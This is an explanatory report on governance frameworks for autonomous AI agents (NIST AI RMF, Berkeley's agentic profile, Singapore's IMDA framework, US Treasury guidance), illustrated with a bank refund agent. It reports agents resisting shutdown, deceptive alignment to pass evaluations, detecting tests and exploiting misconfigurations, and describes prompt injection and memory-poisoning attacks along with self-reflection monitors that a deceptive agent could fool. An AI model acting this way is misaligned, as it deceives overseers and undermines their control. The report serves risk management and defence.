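# Risk management frameworks for autonomous AI agents, including persistence and behavioural drift

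## AI agents and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. A risk management framework gives an organisation a structured method for identifying what could go wrong with such a system, judging how bad it would be, reducing the risk and deciding who is responsible for the risk that remains. Several of the newer frameworks for agents build on *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (January 2023), a general document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

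Agents are difficult for a general framework to cover for two reasons. They can persist, meaning that their state, operation, access or effort continues beyond a single task or session. Their behaviour can also drift, meaning that over time they come to act differently from how they acted when the organisation approved them. The 2023 text doesn't discuss agents, but it does include provisions on monitoring, shutdown and retirement, so only what the newer frameworks add to those provisions should count as their contribution.

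### What an agent consists of

A bank's card business might use an agent to handle customer refunds. If a customer writes that a hotel charged her twice for one night, the agent looks up both charges in the card ledger, compares them with the hotel's booking record, checks the bank's refund policy, credits the second charge to her account and sends her a message. No employee is involved unless the refund exceeds a limit, such as $200. The agent must then wait for a person's permission, a step called an approval point.

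At the centre sits the model, here a large language model that the bank rents from an outside developer. On its own a model only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns the text into actions, and it works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a request, for example to search the ledger for charges by this hotel.
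3. The harness checks that the agent has permission for the request, runs the search and sends back the result.
4. The model makes its next request, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness cuts it off.

The model's tools are the functions it can call (ledger search, payment, email). Memory is what the harness stores and later feeds back to the model, such as a note that a particular hotel chain often bills twice. Some harnesses also start sub-agents with narrower jobs. The refund agent, for example, might have one that reads photographed receipts and another that looks for signs of fraud. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps on a case.

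The official definition is similar. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines agents as systems that interact with an environment, take in information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. Under this definition, a typical agent has at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives it tools, and larger agents also have sub-agents. The list of components omits memory, which is a gap for the refund agent because two copies with the same model and tools can treat the same customer differently if their stored notes differ.

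### Risk, controls and the owner of a risk

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It calls risk "a function of" the two but does not specify which function. The simplest choice is to multiply them, and hypothetical figures can illustrate the uses and limits of doing so.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and wrongly pays a refund in one case out of 200, at an average loss of $60. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.005 × $60, or $3,000 a month. Suppose also that each month there is a 1% chance that a fraudster finds wording that makes the agent pay out repeatedly, costing $500,000 before anyone notices. That expected loss is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 a month. The expected losses are of similar size, but a sensible bank would treat the two risks differently because it can budget for the small errors, while the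 fraud loss would arrive all at once.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk by reducing either the likelihood of harm or its size. A second check against the merchant's records makes wrong refunds less likely. If it caught two thirds of them, losses of $1,000 a month would remain. A $50,000 limit on daily payouts cuts the loss from fraud to a tenth if an employee reviews the account each time the agent reaches the limit. The expected loss then falls to $500, although the fraudster's chance of success stays the same. Residual risk is the risk that remains after such treatment. NIST's list of responses also includes transferring a risk (through insurance, for instance), avoiding it by not deploying the system, and accepting it.

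NIST leaves the organisation to decide how much residual risk is acceptable, within whatever the law or a regulator already requires. Somebody must then own the risk, meaning that they answer for keeping it within that tolerance. The framework makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about deployment risk. In the refund case, it can easily become unclear who owns the risk, because the developer knows the model and the bank knows the customers. NIST warns that deployers may not recognise how the risks of their own use differ from those the developer saw. For example, a developer could have tested its model thoroughly against requests for dangerous information but never against a customer with a doctored receipt.

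### How the framework is built

The framework is voluntary and written for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST neither certifies organisations that follow it nor penalises those that don't. However, Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison of three major AI governance instruments, that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law also recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

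Four functions organise the text. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the working level of the document.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, roles, training, culture, suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Purpose, context, components and possible impacts of a system |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests before deployment, monitoring after it, quality of the metrics |
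| Manage | 4 | 13 | Priorities, treatment of risks, response to incidents, shutdown |

A reference such as "Manage 2.4" means the fourth subcategory in the second category of the Manage function. NIST says the 72 subcategories are not a checklist, and an organisation may choose which ones to apply. Once it has a governance structure, it may perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move to Map, and then go to Measure or Manage. Govern continues throughout the other three.

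NIST words the subcategories as outcomes already in place, using terms such as "documented", "monitored" and "understood". It seldom specifies who should achieve these outcomes, and it sets no frequencies or numerical thresholds for them. A hospital and a card business can therefore both use the framework, but two banks can also claim to follow the same subcategory while doing very different amounts of work.

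Profiles are meant to reduce that leeway by adapting the framework to one technology or sector while keeping its general structure. NIST's own examples of use-case profiles are hiring and fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity used in many sectors, such as large language models. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work on closing the gap. If the card business now samples the refund agent's decisions once a quarter and wants to do so weekly, the two profiles would show that gap and help the bank estimate the cost of closing it. NIST prescribes no template, so anyone may write a profile, and outside groups have proposed profiles for agents.

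Two other documents are often discussed alongside the framework. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released in July 2024, applies across sectors and identifies twelve risk areas. According to Dhiman, it proposes more than two hundred actions. Confabulation, the confident statement of falsehoods, is one of the risks that *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) highlights from the profile. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for the management system (policies, roles, regular review) through which an organisation governs its AI. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it.

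### The refund agent in the four functions

Under Govern, the bank enters the agent in its inventory of AI systems and names the people accountable for it. It trains the employees who will decide on refunds above $200, since requiring their approval does little good if they approve everything. It also sets how often it will review the arrangement and plans what to do if the rented model fails or the developer withdraws it.

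In the Map step, which comes next, the bank writes down what the agent is for, such as refunds on card purchases but not loans, and what it cannot know, such as whether a guest stayed a second night. It lists the agent's components, including those bought from others. Then it estimates how likely and how large each impact would be, for customers as well as for itself, because a wrongly refused refund that costs the bank nothing in the short run may leave a customer unable to pay her rent. The bank also needs to record different causes separately. The agent may misjudge a case, a customer may manipulate it with a cleverly worded message, or it may do something that nobody directed it to do. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of this last kind of incident. The bank should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

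Under the Measure function, the bank starts with the most significant risks. It runs the agent on cases that resemble live ones and counts wrong payments and wrong refusals. It tests whether hostile messages can trigger payouts, whether the agent reveals one customer's data to another, and whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds for equally good claims. NIST calls for regular assessments that involve people who did not build the system, or independent assessors, and for organisations to record which risks they cannot measure. The bank continues monitoring after the agent goes live and gives customers a way to report problems and appeal.

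In the Manage function, the bank uses the results to decide whether the agent should go live. It is also supposed to consider alternatives without AI, and an obvious one here is a fixed rule that could refund exact duplicate charges. If the agent still seems worth having, the bank sets the payout limit and the approval point, documents the residual risk and gives someone the authority to switch the agent off. When something goes wrong, the bank tells the affected customers. When the developer supplies a new model or the agent gets a new tool, the bank returns to the Map function.

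### What the 2023 text already contains on drift, monitoring and shutdown

In the appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software, NIST writes that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance and triggers for "corrective maintenance due to data, model, or concept drift". The framework does not define the three terms. In ordinary machine-learning usage, data drift is a change in the inputs (customers who used to dispute hotel bills start to dispute subscriptions), and concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input (the bank rewrites its refund policy). Model drift is a looser term for the resulting loss of accuracy. All three come from predictive modelling. Behavioural drift in agents is a broader concept, but the 2023 framework already included the idea that an approved system can become outdated.

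Measure 2.4 already covers monitoring the "functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components" once the system is "in production". Including components matters for an agent because its tools and sub-agents can change while the model stays the same. Manage 3.2 extends regular monitoring to the pre-trained models used in development, which is relevant to a bank that rents its model. Manage 4.1 requires post-deployment monitoring plans, with mechanisms for "appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery, and change management".

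Under Manage 2.4, the subcategory on shutdown, an organisation has mechanisms in place, and has assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that show "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use". The framework's discussion of safety includes, among practical approaches, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down, modify or have people intervene in "systems that deviate from intended or expected functionality". Where a system presents unacceptable risk, NIST says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage that risk.

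Govern 1.7 covers retirement and requires procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" and without increasing risk.

The NIST framework of January 2023 already calls for monitoring AI systems in use, being able to shut them off and planning for their retirement, so a framework for agents that tells a bank only to do these things adds nothing. NIST does not specify which recorded behaviour the bank should compare its agent with, how large a deviation should count, or how quickly a shutdown must take effect. A bank could plausibly claim to satisfy the shutdown provision, Manage 2.4, with either a telephone number for the on-call engineer or a switch that freezes the agent's payments within a second.

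### Revision of the framework and the change of name

NIST is revising the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, and in August NIST still described the revised version as in progress. No finished revision appears to have come out by December 2026, so version 1.0 remains the reference text. The only publicly stated instruction for the revision comes from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions would most clearly affect the category on workforce diversity (Govern 3) and would not change the provisions on monitoring and shutdown. It is unclear whether the new version will also cover agents.

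An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter documents they have already issued. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal briefing, explains that for now the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. In federal documents, the term therefore does not carry the other meaning of "superintelligence", a system far more capable than any human. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate.

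Both vocabularies will remain in use for some time. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name, "AI Risk Management Framework". The OCC, which regulates national banks, already uses "SI" in its framework for bank examiners, which covers payments and customer service and so is directly relevant to a refund agent. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* refers to NIST's own centre for this work as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The October guide by NIST, NSA and CISA refers to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evidently the same body under a new name.

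## What agent-specific frameworks add to the NIST framework

The NIST framework covers agents because NIST's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", as *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agentic AI and the law, points out. Critics think the framework lacks detail, and that an organisation could work through all four of its functions in good faith and still overlook the ways agents fail. Early in 2026 the government of Singapore and a research centre at UC Berkeley each published a framework with more specific guidance, and NIST began its own programme on standards for agents.

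### Why the general text may be too thin

The critics base their argument on four features of agents: they act in long sequences, reach other systems through tools, carry state from one task to the next, and delegate to one another.

An agent can do harm during a task even when its final output is correct. Suppose the refund agent looks up a customer's card history and then pastes all of it into an email to the hotel about the disputed charge. The bank permits both steps, and the customer gets the right refund. A test that scored only the refund would miss the leak. Errors can also build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing a 20-step case with no errors is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real errors aren't independent, because an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it, so the figure only illustrates the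 effect of length.

A trial in Singapore gives some evidence for examining the whole trajectory. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Google and three government bodies tested computer-use agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would. In one use case, the agent helped people apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it left out personal details that the application didn't need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. The output revealed the problem, but the testers needed the log to look for a cause. The diagnosis is still tentative, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it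 did.

Tools raise a different problem because they can make it hard to define where the system ends. If the refund agent has only a ledger search and a payment function, the bank's list of components under Map is short and fairly stable. If the bank adds a web browser, the agent can do roughly what a clerk with a browser can do, and any page it reads may contain a prompt injection, which is text that manipulates the agent into following an attacker's instructions. The Singapore testers tried this with a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions, and in some instances the agent then opened arbitrary web addresses. A component list written before launch would not have included those sites.

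State matters because working agents often keep memory from earlier sessions, while tests usually start without any. A customer might persuade the refund agent to store a note that the bank always refunds charges from a certain merchant. The note could then affect decisions about other customers a week later, which a test with an empty memory would not show.

Finally, agents that work well separately can fail together. In an IMDA example similar to the refund case, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks any above a threshold. Testing gets harder as the number of agents grows. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in an IMDA case study, runs 26 agents around the clock. They form 325 possible pairs (26 × 25 ÷ 2), as well as larger groups, and testing each agent alone covers none of these combinations. Delegation also makes authority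 harder to establish. IMDA notes that current authentication systems typically assume a single individual, so they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts its own sub-agents.

### Whether the existing functions are enough

The reply is that the general framework already has a place for each of these problems. Measure 2.4 covers the behaviour of a system and its components, which can include every step of a trajectory. The bank can record external tools under Map, assign responsibility for sub-agents under Govern, and put changes to memory through the change management that Manage 4.1 calls for. IMDA itself describes the risks as familiar, because agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. On this view, the bank needs people who understand agents and can fill in the subcategories properly, and another document would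 mostly add paperwork.

This is a good argument against replacing the NIST framework, but a weaker one against supplementing it. Under the general text, a bank that tests only an agent's final answers can still claim to monitor "behavior". A profile that calls for tests of whole trajectories would rule out that interpretation. Whether such a supplement is needed depends on how well organisations can work out the details of the general text without help, and so far the evidence on that is mostly opinion.

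In early 2026, NIST asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise more than 80 substantive comments from March. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing documents rather than create a parallel regime. Amazon, Microsoft, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and others wanted agent-specific profiles or overlays. An overlay is a selection of security controls from a general catalogue that fits one kind of system.

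NIST encouraged that answer to some extent by pointing respondents to its existing documents and asking whether those needed extensions for agents. Many respondents sell AI or security products, and the trade associations that responded wanted guidance to stay voluntary and non-prescriptive. Even so, companies with reasons to prefer light guidance accepted that agents need something extra. Their usual reason, which is close to the critics' own argument, was that agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and many steps at machine speed.

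The comments were more specific than the NIST framework about where a control should sit. Respondents widely considered the leading threat to be indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive through a web page or document that the agent reads. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore argued for at least one fixed check outside the model. In the bank's case, the payment system would reject any refund above $200 that an employee had not approved. A prompt telling the agent to ask first would not count as such a check, although NIST's general text allows either arrangement.

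Expert rankings give more qualified support for an agentic framework. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society and refined the results in a workshop, with more than 20 contributors in total. A risk management framework for agentic AI ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness among the priorities for AI security. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third for importance, so the participants seem to have considered control over agents' access more urgent than a general risk management framework.

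The paper discloses substantial conflicts of interest. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI laboratories and whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents and could gain customers if organisations adopted the recommendations on agentic AI. RAND, where several of the other authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. That is a useful safeguard, but the exact ranks still deserve little weight because there were so few participants. The result mainly shows that some well-placed people think such a framework would be worth its cost.

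### The Berkeley profile

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, written by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues as an extension of the NIST framework, in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a detailed news account, gives the profile's length as 67 pages, while Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical commentary, gives 55. PPC Land describes many of the profile's provisions as mandates, but a university centre cannot impose them.

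Under Govern, the Berkeley team recommends policies on three matters that the general text leaves open: which decisions an agent may make on someone's behalf, which tools it may use, and whether it may set intermediate goals of its own. The team also divides responsibilities along the supply chain. Developers build defences into planning and tool use, and vendors disclose the risks of their workflows. Buyers write agent-specific safeguards into contracts and have suppliers disclose the agent's autonomy level. Users give clear objectives and review requests for approval. This division would help settle who is responsible for each of the refund agent's risks.

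The Map function has the longest list of additions. PPC Land counts seven groups of risk and describes six of them by name:

- Discrimination and toxicity, including feedback loops that amplify bias and new inequalities between people with better and worse agents.
- Privacy and security, including leaks from an agent's memory and malicious prompts that spread between agents as a computer worm would.
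- Misinformation, especially when other agents reuse one agent's false output.
- Malicious use, such as fraud on a large scale or the automation of several stages of a cyberattack.
- Human-computer interaction, including excessive trust in agents that seem human.
- Loss of control, in which agents outrun or undermine oversight, interfere with shutdown, or acquire resources and spread on their own.

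PPC Land also describes deceptive alignment, in which an agent misrepresents its abilities or intentions to pass an evaluation while pursuing a different goal. Loss of control is the clearest addition, but several of these groups overlap with NIST's Generative AI Profile, which, according to Irigoyen and colleagues, already covers harmful content, privacy and cybersecurity.

The guidance on measurement is more concrete. If the bank split the refund agent into several sub-agents, it would compare their joint results with those of individual agents working on parts of the same task. It would also compare the agent with its own past performance and, where the bank has the figures, with human staff. Testers would then deliberately make conditions worse, for example by disabling the ledger search halfway through a case or imposing a deadline. For security, they would first test the fixed protections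 outside the model and then the model's resistance to hostile prompts.

The Berkeley team also warns against testing capabilities only one at a time, since dangerous behaviour may require several together. Reading a customer's file and sending email are each fairly harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the file. These recommendations make it harder to pass off a few sample answers as an evaluation, but PPC Land reports no pass marks or testing frequencies, so some of the NIST framework's leeway remains.

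For the Manage function, the team proposes three tiers of oversight: automated monitoring for routine actions, human review of anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee for the most critical issues. "Guardian" agents may monitor other agents in lower-stakes settings. Where people can't see an agent's reasoning well enough, the team recommends treating the agent as untrusted and confining it with external controls. Stanford Law School objects that some of the proposed controls would work only if the problem they are meant to solve did not exist.

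The Berkeley team acknowledges several limits, PPC Land reports. Definitions of agentic AI vary. Methods for measuring emergent behaviour (behaviour that arises only when components interact), deception and long-term harm remain underdeveloped, and models have sometimes detected that they were being tested. Good evaluation takes expertise and money, and competitive pressure may lead companies to skimp on both. The logs that make an agent traceable can also be used for surveillance. The most serious limit is poor measurement, because it is worst for loss of control, where the profile adds most to the general framework.

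### Autonomy levels

The Berkeley profile grades agents from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and the user only observes. At L4 and L5, it calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs, and permissions based on a person's or agent's role. NIST's general text recognises different degrees of autonomy but doesn't attach particular controls to them.

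IMDA describes human involvement in four steps:

1. The agent proposes actions, and a person reviews and approves every one.
2. The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps.
3. The agent works alone but needs approval at critical steps or after failures.
4. The agent works without approval, and a person may audit its actions afterwards.

The refund agent, with its $200 limit, is at the third step. It would probably also be near the top of Berkeley's scale.

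Greater autonomy does not always mean greater risk. An agent that summarises internal meetings without supervision may be more autonomous than the refund agent but do much less damage. IMDA therefore considers autonomy together with what it calls action-space, the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. An organisation that based its controls on autonomy alone could overspend on the summariser and neglect a more closely supervised agent that can move money.

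One agent can also have several levels. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA's account gives no error rates from before or after the change, so the example shows that a company can use such levels but not how much harm they prevent. For the bank, the same method might mean automatic refunds of exact duplicates, employee approval for disputed hotel stays, and no agent involvement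 when a customer alleges fraud by the bank's own staff.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's minister for digital development launched the first version of the country's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It builds on Singapore's general framework from 2020 and is not a NIST profile. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added coverage of risks from multi-agent systems, guidance on managing changes, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

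The advice has four dimensions, beginning with assessing and limiting the risks in advance. IMDA lists five factors that affect the size of a possible harm:

- the setting in which the agent works
- access to sensitive data
- access to external systems
- the range of permitted actions
- how easily someone can reverse those actions

Another five affect its likelihood:

- autonomy
- the complexity of the task
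- the complexity of the system
- exposure to external systems
- reliance on an outside provider

A refund agent that only drafts decisions for an employee would score better than one that pays customers and emails hotels. IMDA does not weight the factors, so a bank must decide how many bad scores make a project unacceptable.

IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block access to it instead of writing "do not use this tool" in the agent's instructions. In May IMDA applied this approach to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with permissive default settings. It advised organisations to avoid creating one agent with unrestricted access and to keep the software off devices that hold sensitive data. It also advised them to enforce human approval through the surrounding system, because an agent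 may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

The next dimension is human accountability. IMDA sets out responsibilities for senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, and it advises deployers to settle security and data protection obligations in their contracts with suppliers. If a supplier offers too little visibility or control, the deployer should limit what the agent does, such as by removing its access to sensitive data. IMDA also advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to check that approvers remain attentive.

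The technical dimension covers the agent's whole life cycle. Before deployment, testers should check whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. They should repeat the tests many times, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. If a failure occurs in one run out of 1,000 and the runs are independent, 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999^100). About 3,000 runs would raise the chance to 95%. A refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would still fail this way about ten times a month.

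Testing should also cover what data each user can get from an agent. City Developments Limited, a property company, used an agent to answer staff questions from internal data. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested it with seven user accounts and four areas of data. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually asked indirect questions about areas outside their permissions, such as a hotel's revenue. This is a much harder test to pass than a single direct request for forbidden data. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

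IMDA recommends launching agents gradually after testing, monitoring them continuously, and matching the depth of each review to the change being made. A small edit to a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one.

The last dimension concerns the people who use agents. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which human to contact if it fails. Employees who work with agents need training and enough practice to keep their own skills. If the refund agent did all the routine work for two years and then broke down, the bank could find that nobody remembered how to investigate a disputed charge. NIST's general text covers training, but IMDA treats the loss of basic skills as a separate risk to business continuity.

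### A deployer's checklist and loss of control

The Singapore framework is easier to use for a business with a limited task in mind. IMDA's main list of risks contains wrong actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It omits loss of control in the Berkeley sense, where agents spread or resist shutdown. IMDA mostly plans for an agent that makes mistakes or is compromised by an attacker, whereas the Berkeley framework also covers an agent that works against the people supervising it.

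Many of the controls are the same for a confused agent and a deceptive one. Least privilege, for example, limits the damage from either. The difference matters when a control relies on the agent's honesty. IMDA's sample controls include prompting an agent to reflect on whether its plan follows instructions and logging its reasoning for a person to check. These may catch an honest misunderstanding, but a deceptive agent could give reassuring answers. Treating some agents as untrusted, as Berkeley advises, is safer but takes more effort.

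According to PPC Land, the Berkeley team cites evidence that advanced models can resist shutdown and try to preserve themselves. NIST, NSA and CISA also take uninstructed behaviour seriously. Their October guide recommends controls that assume agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, so it is only indirect evidence about a refund agent. IMDA's checklist is probably the better place to start for an agent with two narrow tools and a payout limit, but a framework for an agent that can write and run code for hours with broad credentials should address loss of control seriously.

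The AI Agent Risk Management Framework, another proposal from outside NIST, builds on four dimensions of agency. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a draft agentic profile prepared with AI assistance, so an organisation should check it against NIST's text before relying on it.

### What NIST has published on agents

NIST's centre for AI standards, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead". The programme's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. At the launch, NIST pointed the public to the request for information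 on security and to a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. It also planned listening sessions on sector-specific barriers to adoption.

By December 2026 the work on identity had produced the most visible results. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a NIST blog series on the subject in August. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written with co-authors from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, followed in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape the ten tenets in the second post. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten. A detailed practice guide is still to come.

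NIST has also worked on incidents, though apparently as a separate project. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says NIST presented the October guide as progress on the White House AI Action Plan. The guide has ten voluntary practices and defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review explains that actions resulting from a prompt injection count as instructed. So if a fraudster's message tricked the refund agent into paying, the bank would treat the case as an attack. The new definition would apply only if the agent departed from its task without such direction. In their March comments, Anthropic and Microsoft had argued that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The new definition covers part of that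 gap.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes further plans, including an update to NIST's main incident-response guide and separate guidance on autonomous agents. None of the published documents is the agent-specific profile or overlay that respondents to the request for information often wanted. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued an agentic profile of the AI Risk Management Framework.

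NIST's choice of technical standards could also affect competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several companies want their own approach to agent identity to become the foundation, and that the winner could gain a lasting advantage. They expect even a voluntary NIST standard to influence negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. Only one respondent, an association of app developers, raised competition directly, warning that guidance designed for the largest companies could exclude small ones.

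### Additions by NIST function

IMDA doesn't organise its advice by NIST function, so the table places each recommendation under the function with the closest subject.

| NIST function | What the general text calls for | What the Berkeley profile adds, according to PPC Land | What IMDA adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, accountable people, training and oversight of suppliers | Rules on delegated decisions, tools and sub-goals; duties for developers, vendors, buyers and users; oversight that increases with autonomy | Duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users; agent-specific contract terms; protection of employees' basic skills |
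| Map | Purpose, context, components and possible impacts | Seven groups of agent risks, including loss of control; risks from combined capabilities and from several agents | Ten listings of risk factors for impact and likelihood; separate assessment of action-space and autonomy |
| Measure | Tests before deployment, monitoring in use and records of what the organisation can't measure | Comparisons with single agents, human staff and past performance; tests under degraded conditions; two-stage security tests | Repeated tests of whole workflows, tool use and policy compliance; tests of agents alone and together |
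| Manage | Priorities, treatment of risks, incident response, shutdown and retirement | Three tiers of oversight; external confinement of untrusted agents; automatic and manual shutdown | Limits enforced outside the model; gradual launch; specific responses to alerts; review according to the size of a change |

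## Financial services frameworks and AI agents

Finance probably has the most detailed sector version of the NIST framework, largely because banks were already used to this kind of work. Government examiners inspect them, and many keep an inventory of their mathematical models, which their own staff test. US regulators issued guidance on this in 2011. That guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and organisational structures, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, describes examiners working through a spreadsheet, asking who owns each control, looking at the test evidence and tracking repairs.

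In February 2026 the US Treasury released a voluntary framework that puts AI into much the same format, with 230 control objectives. A control objective is a statement of what a control must achieve, and an auditor can ask for evidence that the control achieves it. Two months later the bank regulators replaced the 2011 model guidance and left AI agents out of the new version. A US bank with a refund agent can therefore use the Treasury's objectives for AI in general, but the regulators' model guidance doesn't cover the agent.

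### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

More than 100 financial organisations worked on the framework, from community banks to multinational ones, and NIST took part. The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) is a detailed guide to its structure, though KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services for applying it.

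In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury mentions consumer protection but also says the framework and an accompanying glossary support "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI". Braswell (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, notes that the framework is meant to complement those a bank already has. Use of the framework and glossary is voluntary, but the law firm ZwillGen expects the framework to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026).

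The framework has four parts:

- The AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire places an organisation in one of four stages according to how it uses AI.
- The Risk and Control Matrix lists the 230 control objectives. Each entry names the related risk and the stages at which the objective applies, with some advice on implementation.
- The Guidebook contains instructions for the questionnaire and the matrix.
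- The Control Objective Reference Guide has sample controls and examples of evidence for every objective, and runs to more than 400 pages.

### From a NIST subcategory to evidence

NIST's framework stops at subcategories. In the Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*, a set of comments to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, CRI describes its control objectives as a "fourth tier". The branch on legal requirements looks like this:

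| Level | Reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Function | GV | The organisation has a culture of risk management |
| Category | GV-1 | Policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks are in place and effective |
| Subcategory | GV-1.1 | The organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI |
| Control objective | GV-1.1.1 | The organisation builds laws, contracts and sector rules into its policies and operations, and verifies "ongoing compliance as requirements evolve" |

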